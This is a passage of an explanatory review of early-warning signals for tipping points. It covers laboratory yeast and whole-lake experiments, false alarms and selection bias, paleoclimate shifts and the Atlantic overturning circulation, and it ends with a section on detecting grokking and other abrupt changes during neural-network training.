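
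### Yeast with a known tipping point

Dai and colleagues used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell can feed on sugar its neighbours release. A yeast population grows about 40% faster per cell at intermediate densities than at low ones. If it becomes too sparse, it may not grow fast enough to replace its losses.

The researchers controlled those losses by moving a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium each day and discarding the rest. At a *dilution factor* of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the yeast had to double between nine and ten times a day to keep its numbers steady. Raising the dilution factor has the same effect as raising the death rate.

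To map the tipping point, they then started cultures at many densities at each of eight dilution factors and watched which survived. At intermediate factors, cultures below a critical density died out, while denser ones settled at a stable level. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose, until the two met and no culture could survive. In another yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) put the tipping point at a dilution factor between 1,400 and 1,600, with a best estimate of about 1,505.

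This is the cleanest of the three laboratory tests because the map showed that the yeast had two alternative states with a fold bifurcation between them. The researchers knew roughly where the fold was without relying on the warning signals, so if a signal had failed to rise, they could have concluded that the signal was at fault. In the cyanobacteria experiment, a missing signal might also have meant that the model had put the tipping point in the wrong place.

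The researchers looked for slowing-down signals by letting at least 46 cultures settle at each dilution factor and measuring them daily for five days. They also tested how well cultures withstood a larger shock by adding 30 grams of salt per litre for one day.

| Dilution factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| 250 | Cultures always reached a stable density |
| 825 | A one-day salt shock wiped the cultures out |
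| About 1,000 | Fluctuations in density began to grow substantially |
| Above 1,200 | The typical duration of a fluctuation rose from under two days to more than a week |
| About 1,500 to 1,600 | Tipping point |

The fluctuations more than doubled in size before the tipping point, and more than quadrupled relative to the average density, which was falling. Cultures also took longer to return to their stable density, as the theory predicts.

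The salt test shows that these signals can give little warning that a population is vulnerable. Cultures at a dilution factor of 825 could not survive a single day of salt exposure, even though their fluctuations had not yet grown much.

*Skewness*, a popular indicator that measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, did not change systematically in the yeast, although it had received some support from the water fleas and a lake experiment. Simulations suggested that even 46 cultures were too few to reveal a change. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023) later reproduced the yeast results and added further indicators, but it used the same data, so it isn't an independent replication.

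The yeast experiment can't give a lead time in days, because each culture stayed at one dilution factor and never moved towards collapse. In later work, the group drove cultures towards collapse by slowly raising the death rate or reducing the nutrients. Relative variation and autocorrelation rose before the collapse in both cases, but how well they worked as warning signals depended on how the yeast responded to the particular change.

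The number of cultures is a bigger difficulty for practical use. With 46 cultures, five days of measurements gave 230 readings at each dilution factor. A fisheries manager with only one stock of cod would need 230 days to collect as many daily readings, and these would contain less information because successive readings from one population resemble each other. Conditions might also change in the meantime. On the other hand, Jeff Gore, who led the yeast research, told MIT News that a tipping point may be a reasonable explanation for a sudden change in the wild but is very hard to prove there.

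### Adding bass to Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test of the signals in a whole lake by Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues. Over three years, they gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake, near the border between Wisconsin and Michigan, and left neighbouring Paul Lake alone as a reference.

Bass eat small fish, which eat water fleas and other tiny animals, which in turn eat algae. More bass should therefore mean fewer small fish, more of the tiny animals and less algae. A food web with many small fish and few bass resists this change, because small fish compete with young bass and may eat them. Once adult bass have reduced the small fish, more young bass survive, so the new food web also sustains itself.

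The researchers measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, to track how much algae the water contained. Chlorophyll fluctuations in Peter Lake grew larger and took longer to fade. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) also describes rising variance and autocorrelation in the lake's water-quality and plankton data. The warnings appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. They also appeared in the algae, several steps below the bass in the food chain, which suggests that a monitoring programme might detect trouble without measuring the species that causes it.

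The year of warning is measured to the end of the food web's reorganisation, which had already begun when the signals appeared, so the time left to prevent the change may have been shorter. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass at that stage would have stopped it. The experiment also treated only one lake. Comparison with Paul Lake helps rule out the weather, which was the same at both lakes, but it can't rule out something that happened only in Peter Lake. For example, each addition of bass was a disturbance that could have made the algae fluctuate more.

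### Stopping a bloom

In a later experiment, a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia acted on the warning. They gradually added nutrients to Peter Lake, imitating runoff from farms or a city. They added nutrients continuously to a second lake and none to a third.

Every day the team updated its statistics and compared Peter Lake with the lake that received no nutrients, accumulating evidence until there was enough to trigger a warning. If each day's readings were twice as probable for a lake that had left its normal range as for one that hadn't, ten independent days would multiply the odds that the lake had left its range by about 1,000. Readings on neighbouring days are similar, so real evidence builds up more slowly. A higher threshold for the warning reduces false alarms but also shortens the lead time. The team set its stopping criteria in advance, so nobody could pick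 the best moment with hindsight.

When Peter Lake crossed the limits, the team stopped adding nutrients. The algae soon declined, and conditions became similar to those in the lake without added nutrients. Meanwhile, a large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving them. Pace said in the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (2017) that the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

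Most earlier evidence for these signals came from people searching records after a system had tipped. Pace's team had to decide while the algae were still growing, using only the readings so far. Their result shows that a warning can come early enough to be useful.

Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If a town closes a factory after an alarm and no disaster follows, the closure may have prevented one or the alarm may have been false. The continuously enriched lake helps because it suggests what would have happened in Peter Lake if nutrient additions had continued. But the two lakes may have differed in other ways, and a single pair can't show how often the intervention would work.

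It is also unclear how much the slowing-down statistics contributed. A simpler rule, such as stopping the nutrients when chlorophyll passes a fixed level, might have worked as well. To find out, researchers would need to apply both rules to the same lakes and compare their lead times and false alarms.

The team could stop the nutrients at once because it was adding them itself. Runoff from farmland is much harder to stop, and phosphorus that has built up in soil and lake mud can keep feeding algae for years. A two-week warning is of little use when the remedy takes that long. Pace said that the warnings can help people manage blooms if they can cut nutrients or treat the algae quickly, but that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

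### Signals from space, size and movement

Long records are expensive to collect, so Dai and colleagues hoped that patterns in space could supplement the standard statistics. If each part of a lake recovers more slowly from disturbances, differences across the lake should grow, while neighbouring parts should become more alike because mixing has more time to act. A few detailed maps might then reveal a slowing recovery that would otherwise take a long series of measurements to detect.

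Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, tested spatial signals in a lake enriched with nutrients. Before the algae bloomed, spatial variance, spatial autocorrelation and a new index based on extreme values all changed as the theory predicts. The researchers detected no such changes in a reference lake without added nutrients. This is encouraging because the signals were visible even though moving water can blur the patterns that living things create.

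Dai (2014), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, looked for a spatial form of slowing down in laboratory yeast. A patch with bad conditions also lowers the density of the yeast populations connected to it. The *recovery length* is the distance from the bad patch at which density returns to normal, and it should grow as the tipping point approaches. A fishery manager might look for the same effect near an overfished area, although the distance would mean little unless the fish moved between places in a fairly simple way.

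Other experiments measure individual organisms as well as counting them. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, studied *Didinium*, a single-celled predator. They fed each population about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then changed the food supply in four ways. They tracked the predators' numbers and body size over 45 days. Adding body size to the usual signals improved the predictions. A hungry predator may shrink before it dies, so body size can give a warning while the count is still normal.

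More recently, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually added a pollutant to populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, while an automated system recorded data on individuals. In theory, stress would change the organisms' behaviour first, then their form, and finally their numbers. The changes did come in a predictable order, and one of them was a decline in movement speed.

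These signals may be easier to interpret than autocorrelation, because a biologist can see that the animals are small or slow and ask why. But they are less general. Food shortage can make animals shrink, while a new predator might eat them without making the survivors smaller. Monitors therefore need some idea of the threat before choosing which trait to measure.

### What selected systems can and cannot prove

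In these experiments, the researchers understood fairly well why the system might tip, and they chose the transition before they looked for a warning. They applied the pressure slowly or waited for each population to settle, measured often enough to see disturbances fade, and usually had an undisturbed population or lake for comparison. This good experimental design justifies the conclusion that slowing down occurs before some real transitions and that people can sometimes act on it.

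People who monitor wild ecosystems rarely have all these advantages. A forest ranger may get one survey a year, face drought, disease and logging at the same time, and have no similar forest nearby for comparison. The experiments don't show how much weaker the signals become when one of these advantages is missing, because nobody removed them one at a time.

They also provide little evidence about false alarms. If a warning system raises no alarm during a study of one quiet lake, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 95% per lake, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. It would take 29 quiet lakes without a false alarm to bring that upper limit below 10%. Pace's experiment used the lake without added nutrients to define normal conditions, so that lake can't also serve as an independent test of the false-alarm rate.

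Systems in constant conditions are an easy test. A harder one would use systems under pressure that grows but stops short of the tipping point. The yeast experiment included something close to this. Cultures at a dilution factor of 1,400 fluctuated widely and recovered slowly, but they could persist as long as nobody raised the factor or gave them a large shock. An alarm would have been a correct sign of fragility, but not of imminent collapse.

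Such experiments, however many, would not show how common dangerous transitions are among lakes that researchers have not selected, which affects how many alarms would be correct. Finding out requires testing the signals on ordinary monitoring records. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from such records.

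## Transitions without warning and false alarms

Slowing-down signals can fail in two ways. Some systems tip while still recovering from disturbances at the normal speed, and others recover more and more slowly without ever tipping. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve either problem, because a better estimate of the recovery rate doesn't help if the rate didn't change before the collapse or changed for a harmless reason.

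### Shocks that tip a stable system

In a *noise-induced transition*, chance fluctuations add up and carry the system across the boundary even though the stable state hasn't weakened. A marble can roll out of an unchanged cup in the same way if it gets several nudges in the same direction. A single large shock from outside can also push a system across the boundary. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* gives the example of a sudden, dramatic increase in fishing that pushes a population past its threshold.

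Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, explain why chance transitions give so little warning. The typical wait for a transition grows exponentially with the square of the distance to the boundary, while the crossing time grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Suppose a clear lake has a recovery time of ten days. If the boundary is four standard deviations from the stable state, the typical wait is roughly 30 times as long as it would be at three. But a fluctuation that has reached one standard deviation and goes on to cross the boundary takes only about 14 days to reach the farther one, compared with 11 days for the nearer one. The lake could therefore stay clear for decades and then tip within a couple of weeks.

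Someone who knew where the boundary was could still estimate the chance of a crossing in any given year, much as engineers estimate the chance of a flood. But for a stable lake, that estimate would be the same the day before the collapse began as ten years earlier.

### Conditions that change too fast

A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can follow, which is called a *rate-induced transition*. For example, a forest could die out if its suitable climate moved north faster than its seeds could spread, even if it would have thrived had the same change happened more slowly.

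A small change to the fold equation shows how this works:

d*x*/d*t* = *c* − (*x* − *m*)²

Here *c* stays fixed and *m* moves. For any fixed *m*, there is a stable state at *m* + √*c* and a boundary at *m* − √*c*. If *m* rises at a speed *v*, the difference *y* = *x* − *m* follows

d*y*/d*t* = *c* − *v* − *y*²

and *y* can settle down only if *v* is less than *c*. With *c* = 0.25, the system can keep up with any speed below 0.25. If *m* suddenly starts to move at 0.5, the system falls behind and crosses the boundary after about three units of time, when *m* has moved by about 1.6. The same move at a speed of 0.1 would have done no harm.

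This system recovers at the same rate at every fixed value of *m*, so measurements made before *m* starts to change would not reveal the danger. The usual signals could work if the speed of that change rose gradually towards 0.25, because recovery would slow, but they would have nothing to detect if the speed jumped.

Johannes Lohmann and Peter Ditlevsen found this kind of tipping in a global ocean model in 2021. Even a small increase in the fresh water entering the North Atlantic could make the model's main Atlantic circulation collapse if it happened quickly enough. Because the model was chaotic, no single critical speed separated safe increases from dangerous ones.

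### Chaos and silent variables

Hastings and Wysham (2010) argue in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* that many ecological systems will not show the typical warning signals. They say these systems cannot be pictured as a marble in a smooth cup, because their internal feedbacks combine with a variable environment.

Boettiger and colleagues give the example of a simulated food chain of three species living in six connected patches. The populations at first fluctuate chaotically, following fixed rules but never settling into a repeating pattern. When the environment becomes slightly more variable, the top predator dies out and the other species switch to a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as this threshold approaches. In another chaotic model, of a prey population under growing pressure from predators, the variance falls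 before the prey go extinct, so a manager watching for rising variance would be falsely reassured.

Warning signals can also fail in systems that aren't chaotic. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that the most common signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models. A system with several variables recovers at different speeds in different directions. Suppose the total number of fish in a lake recovers quickly from disturbances, while the balance between young and adult fish recovers ever more slowly. If the weather affects young and adults without changing this balance, the slowing will never show up in the fluctuations. Monitors who count only the total could miss it too. They would need to understand the mathematics of the approaching collapse to know beforehand which variable to watch, and Boerlijst and colleagues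 point out that people often gain that knowledge only afterwards.

### Slowing down before a harmless change

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested for false alarms in a standard model of grazed vegetation. By changing how much vegetation the land could support, they made the vegetation collapse abruptly, decline sharply but continuously, or decline gently with no threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gentle decline. Both also rose before transcritical and Hopf bifurcations.

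In the gentle case, the recovery rate, in the model's units, is 1 without grazing and drops to 0.5 when the grazing rate reaches 1, by which point half the vegetation has gone. The recovery rate then rises again as the vegetation continues to shrink. For readings one unit of time apart, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61 and then falls back. In the earlier fold example of slowing down, an autocorrelation of 0.61 meant the system was three-quarters of the way to an abrupt collapse. Autocorrelation alone therefore isn't enough to tell an approaching collapse from a gradual, reversible decline.

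Changes in the vegetation itself may indicate which kind of transition is approaching. Kéfi and colleagues note that a system's state usually changes little before a fold, whereas a population approaching a transcritical bifurcation visibly shrinks towards zero, and one near a Hopf bifurcation oscillates for a while after each disturbance. They still consider slowing down a useful general sign that a system is becoming more sensitive, but conclude that it does not indicate what kind of change to expect or when.

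Variance can also rise because the shocks are growing. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that variability increased before every known crash in the markets it studied, although the markets did not show the slower recovery that theory predicts before a tipping point. Seven other strong increases in variability were false alarms, with no crash after them.

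### Trends that look like warnings

Some false alarms come from the calculation. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple curves that cannot tip, such as exponential growth and logarithmic decay, each with two types of random noise. The standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations.

Their quadratic curve shows why. It rises from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, with random noise whose standard deviation stays at 0.01 throughout, and the analyst examines 500 steps at a time. In the first window the curve is almost flat, so the readings vary only because of the noise and their autocorrelation is about zero. In the last window the curve climbs by almost 0.1, which spreads out the readings and makes neighbouring ones similar. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.03 and their autocorrelation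 about 0.9.

Jäger and Füllsack eliminated all of these false alarms by subtracting the trend, whichever of three methods they used, but rescaling the data eliminated none. In the record of global surface temperature, too, both indicators rose in the raw data but not after they subtracted a moving average. Most ecologists already remove trends, so the study is mainly a warning against skipping that step. Jäger and Füllsack raise but don't settle the question of whether removing a trend can also erase a genuine signal. They suspect that it would be hard to answer from published work because researchers rarely publish studies that find no signal.

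### Studying only the systems that tipped

Researchers have often tested warning signals on famous collapses, because those records are interesting and the date of the change is known. Boettiger and Hastings argued in 2012 that this makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated a population with two stable states under constant conditions, so that it changed only by chance. A few of the simulated populations tipped anyway. They kept only those and calculated the trends in variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, as they would for historical records. The indicators rose more often than they did in the full set of simulations, although no population had been losing stability.

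Selecting populations because they tipped can produce false warning signs. A stable population usually wanders up and down, but one that tips by chance has just made an unusually long run in one direction. During that run, each reading resembles the one before it and the values spread further from the average, both of which are supposed to be signs of slowing down.

Researchers commit what Boettiger and Hastings called the *prosecutor's fallacy* if they mistake the share of collapses that had a signal for the share of signals that lead to a collapse. The name comes from an error in court. Suppose a partial fingerprint matches one person in 10,000, and a prosecutor claims that a suspect who matches has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. In a city of a million people, about 100 would match, so without other evidence the suspect is probably innocent. The prosecutor has confused the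 chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stable populations collapse by chance, and a test raises an alarm in 30% of the records that end in collapse and 5% of the others. A researcher who studies only the 100 collapses will find 30 alarms, rather than the five expected at the 5% rate, and may wrongly conclude that the test detects a loss of stability. Someone who monitored all 10,000 populations would get 525 alarms, of which only 30 preceded a collapse.

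John Drake, who had led the water flea experiment, suggested more hopefully that people might be able to forecast chance transitions if the indicators tend to rise before them. Boettiger and Hastings tested this by repeating their analysis with a system that has only one stable state and therefore can't tip. They kept only the runs in which it fell at least 4 units (about 3.6 standard deviations) below its average. The indicators were again more likely to rise in these runs than in the full set. The pattern therefore comes from any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows.

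The excursion is also short. In this second model, it takes about 500 readings to go from one standard deviation to the limit. The analysis used the last 1,500 readings, so roughly the final third of the supposed early-warning record covers the excursion itself. An alarm at that stage would leave very little time to act.

The bias depends on how often someone takes readings. Boettiger (2012) described a first attempt in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, a page of his online research notebook. In the 129 simulated populations that collapsed, the variance trends beforehand looked much like those in the populations that survived. Four days later he sampled the runs more often, and the false positives appeared, most strongly for variance (*finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*). A yearly record of a collapse that took two weeks would avoid this problem but would also be of little use for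 detecting the approach of a real tipping point.

The argument weakens evidence from cases that people chose because they had collapsed, though it does not show that any particular collapse happened by chance. For example, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediments from a lake that flickered between clear and turbid conditions for years before it became turbid for good. Repeated switching is hard to explain as one chance fluctuation, so it is better evidence than a single rise in variance. But we would also need to know how many lakes flicker for years and stay clear. The controlled experiments with yeast and whole lakes largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose their systems before anything had tipped.

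### Nine lakes with long records

O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals on ordinary monitoring data, including records with no critical transition. They used plankton counts from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They first looked for critical transitions separately in each lake's phytoplankton (mostly algae) and zooplankton (the small animals that eat them). They counted a transition only if the community changed abruptly both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, had two distinct levels of abundance, and showed signs of hysteresis.

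Only four of the 18 communities met all the criteria for a critical transition. Earlier research had identified an abrupt ecological shift in Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, but neither its phytoplankton nor its zooplankton met them all. No lake had a critical transition in both communities. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, because hysteresis becomes visible only if conditions partly reverse.

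They then tested five warning methods on 44 series from before a critical transition and 242 others. Some methods used one series at a time, and others combined several. An *expanding window* adds each new reading to all the earlier ones and gives a warning when an indicator passes a threshold, while a sliding window drops the oldest readings. One of the five methods, EWSNet, is a neural network trained on simulated transitions.

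| Method | Correct, monthly data | Correct, yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series, expanding window | 59% | 71% |
| One series, expanding window | 57% | 67% |
| Several series, sliding window | Not clearly different from 50% | Not clearly different from 50% |
| One series, sliding window | Not clearly different from 50% | 29% |
| EWSNet | About 41% | About 41% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Even the best result, 71%, has a 95% interval of 47% to 87%, so it might be no better than guessing. The standard method, a sliding window applied to one series, did worse than guessing with yearly data.

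These averages combine very different kinds of error. The next table shows how often some of the indicators raised an alarm. The last column is the ratio of the two alarm rates, which is the factor by which an alarm should change the odds of a critical transition. The last two rows are for eigenMAF, the most consistent indicator overall, which follows the most strongly autocorrelated combination of several series.

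| Indicator | Data | Alarm before a critical transition | Alarm in other series | Effect of an alarm on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled data | Monthly | 92% | 80% | × 1.2 |
| EWSNet, unscaled data | Yearly | 88% | 94% | × 0.9 |
| EWSNet, scaled data | Monthly | 12% | 23% | × 0.5 |
| EWSNet, scaled data | Yearly | 8% | 3% | × 2.7 |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 62% | 51% | × 1.2 |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 70% | 48% | × 1.5 |

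With unscaled data, EWSNet detected nearly every transition because it raised an alarm almost all the time. With scaled data, it missed nearly all of them. About 15% of the series in this collection came before a critical transition. An eigenMAF alarm on yearly data would raise the probability that a series comes before a transition from that 15% to about 21%, a small gain for decades of monitoring.

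For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the way of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes that tipped. This made the test easier than real use, because a manager doesn't yet know the outcome. Other choices made it harder. They didn't adapt EWSNet to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so. They applied the single-series methods to every group of plankton with usable data, although theory suggests that only some would show slowing down. They also counted a warning before any other kind of abrupt change as a false alarm, though a manager might have found it useful.

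The results don't contradict the experiments, in which researchers knew what might tip and why. But the results suggest that people can't expect the same statistics to give useful warnings about an unfamiliar lake. O'Brien and colleagues recommend general measures of stability, which don't assume that a critical transition is possible.

### Abrupt climate changes in the distant past

Climate scientists can't experiment on the whole planet, so they have relied heavily on past transitions. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos and colleagues examined eight ancient climate shifts and reported that fluctuations slowed before all of them. This became some of the best-known evidence for early-warning signals. Boettiger later recalled that it also prompted the work on the prosecutor's fallacy. He had remarked to Hastings, his doctoral supervisor, that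 picking such cases from historical records might mean picking transitions that had happened by chance.

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by around 10°C within decades, in what climate scientists call Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen tested whether a stable state had weakened before each warming. If it had, variance and autocorrelation should both have risen, but they did not find this in a detailed ice-core record. They ruled out an approaching bifurcation and concluded that random fluctuations probably triggered the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

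Both studies could be right, since they mostly concern different events and the climate can change abruptly for more than one reason. The ice-core result has also been less settled since 2018, when the climate scientist Niklas Boers looked only at the faster fluctuations and reported significant signals before some of the same warmings. Choosing which fluctuations to examine gives an analyst more chances to find a pattern, but slow variations could also have hidden a real one. Either way, eight past shifts with a signal can't show how often the climate slowed down without then shifting.

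### Is the Atlantic circulation close to tipping?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far North Atlantic the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings makes the northern water dense enough to sink. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt, which could weaken it further until it collapses.

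Scientists have measured the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) continuously across the Atlantic only since 2004, which is too short a record for a process that may take decades. They therefore use *fingerprints*, such as sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland, that should reflect the circulation's strength. In 2021 Boers found significant early-warning signals in eight of these fingerprints, based on temperature and salinity. He concluded that the AMOC might have moved over the past century from relatively stable conditions to a point close to a critical transition.

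Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen went further in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) and estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. They assumed that it was moving steadily towards a fold bifurcation, the point where its stable state would disappear, and extended the trend in its fluctuations to that point.

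This kind of extrapolation is very sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example, the recovery rate had fallen from 1 to 0.71 over 50 years, which put the fold about 50 years away. The fold would be about 95 years away if the current rate were really 0.81, and about 30 years away if it were 0.61.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues, including Boers, made a broader version of this objection in 2024, arguing that the uncertainties are too large to predict when the AMOC or other major parts of the Earth system will tip. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of one fingerprint to represent the whole circulation, and the quality of the old temperature records. Ships' crews took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so researchers have had to fill many gaps.

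Better measurements alone can create a false signal. Suppose the true temperatures have variance 1 and autocorrelation 0.6. If random measurement errors also have variance 1, the recorded autocorrelation is 0.3. When more ships take readings and the error variance falls to 0.1, the recorded autocorrelation rises to about 0.55, although the ocean hasn't changed. The total variance also falls from 2 to 1.1, which would alert a careful analyst. Filling gaps in the data can produce other patterns that are harder to recognise.

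Critics can object to the date without rejecting the warning. An earlier study by Ben-Yami and colleagues, published in 2023, found that gap-filling could produce false signs of slowing down in some cases, but that the signals in the North Atlantic remained significant after allowing for uncertainty in the data. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a review prepared with the help of an AI system, describes other explanations raised by critics that would make the warning itself doubtful. Similar signals could come from natural variation that persists from year to year, known as red noise, or from changes in outside influences on the ocean.

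Physical evidence can strengthen the case made by statistical patterns. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in observations and climate models. The signal agreed with a measure of how much fresh water the circulation brings into the Atlantic, which should affect its stability. The models matched the observed signal only when they had warmed by more than the Paris Agreement's goal. The study concludes that the models probably make the AMOC too stable, so a tipping point could come much earlier than they project. This is plausible, but the same mismatch would arise if something other than lost stability had strengthened the observed signal.

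The AMOC may also collapse in stages. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) built a simple model in which water can stop sinking in one region before another. Each region has its own tipping point, and the standard theory describes the system well only very close to one of them. Further away, the indicators can show different trends depending on the quantity measured. A real warning could therefore precede either a partial weakening or a complete shutdown, and Lohmann found it hard to tell which would follow, or when.

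Even a correct date for the tipping point might not be the date of the collapse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* cites simulations in which the circulation took up to 1,300 years to collapse after passing the tipping point, because fresh water was increasing gradually and the system responded slowly. The review has low confidence in any estimate of the timing. It has medium confidence that the risk of crossing a tipping point rises more than proportionally with cumulative greenhouse gas emissions, which gives governments a reason to cut emissions without waiting for a statistical estimate of the date.

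## Statistical warnings of abrupt change in AI models

AI developers can look for warning signs in a single training run, which gives thousands of measurements of one neural network, or in a series of released models, which gives only a few test scores, each from a different system. A training run is the more promising place to look for critical slowing down, because this occurs in a single system that keeps returning to a stable state while conditions slowly drift.

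### How well a training run fits the theory

A network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training software changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error, on a batch of examples. If it chooses the batches at random, the changes are partly random too, like the effects of weather on a lake.

Suppose that a weight has settled near its best value, where the loss has curvature *h*. Each training step removes a share η*h* of any deviation, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − η*h*. It rises as the curvature falls and the weight becomes less stable, as the theory predicts. But it also rises if the developer lowers the learning rate, as many do during training. If η*h* is 0.2, halving the learning rate raises the autocorrelation from 0.8 to 0.9, although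 the curvature hasn't changed. The variance roughly halves, so an analyst who measured both would have a reason to doubt the warning.

A bigger difficulty is that the weights of a network in training usually aren't in a stable state, because they keep moving towards a lower loss. A network can also have billions of weights, and the slowing may affect only one combination of them. It might not show up in the loss, just as a growing imbalance between young and adult fish might not show up in the total number of fish in a lake.

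### Grokking and the early attempts to predict it

The plateau before *grokking* may be the closest thing to a stable state in training. Grokking happens when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns to handle new ones. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. One network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. It got its training sums right within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to get unseen sums right. Its training accuracy was perfect in between, so nobody could tell from that measure whether the network would ever grok.

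In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that had grokked modular addition and found that it used a method based on trigonometry. The network had first memorised the sums, then built a circuit for the general method, and finally removed what it had memorised. The researchers could therefore measure "hidden progress" while test accuracy was still poor, but they knew what to measure only because they had already worked out how the finished network worked.

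The example of 300 and 7,000 steps comes from *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), in which Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for a signal that required no such knowledge. They trained networks of about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. The pattern of oscillations across the combinations resembled the pattern of test accuracy at step 10,000. Researchers could use this signal to stop runs early if they are unlikely to grok, but it predicts only whether a network will grok, not when.

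Notsawo and colleagues calculated a variance after filtering out the slow trend, so their measure looks like one of the ecologists' indicators. However, they compared different runs and did not test whether the variance rose within a run as grokking approached. They also used the whole training set at every step, so the oscillations came from the training procedure itself, not from randomly chosen batches. High learning rates could make the oscillations larger without leading to grokking.

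*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) uses another kind of variance, the variation in test accuracy when the same network answers the same questions repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. This measures how robust the network is at one moment, not how quickly it recovers over time. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether autocorrelation and variance rise during the plateau before grokking. Such a test would need a constant learning rate and a comparison group of similar networks that never grok.

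### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* measures how degenerate the loss landscape is, meaning how freely the weights can change without making the loss much worse. If *V* is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, in simple cases,

*V* ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For a network with two weights and the loss *x*² + *y*², the acceptable settings form a circle whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only *x*², the second weight makes no difference, and λ drops to ½. A lower coefficient therefore means a more degenerate landscape.

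A sudden change in λ can mark the point where a network switches to a different kind of solution. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used λ to detect stages in the development of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* points out that they detected these stages retrospectively, so the method gives no advance warning. λ is also hard to measure. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated it in small networks by randomly sampling nearby weight settings, but the sampling procedure needed tuning to stay stable.

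### Signals that come before grokking

Some signals arrive too late to be useful. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of a network's weights often falls when the network groks, but this typically happens during or after the transition.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found an earlier signal. The test takes two random batches of examples, A and B. It updates the network on A and then B, starts again from the same weights and updates on B and then A, and measures how far apart the two results are:

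defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η*g*_A‖ ‖η*g*_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, and the denominator corrects for the size of the steps. The order of the steps makes no difference if the slope of the loss is constant. A large defect means the loss landscape is strongly curved. Xu counted an alarm when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level.

The alarm came before grokking in almost every run, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps. There was no alarm for one of the 12 networks that grokked SCAN, a task that involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Increasing the curvature often made networks grok sooner, and suppressing the associated movements of the weights delayed or prevented grokking. This suggests that the signal is part of the process that leads to grokking.

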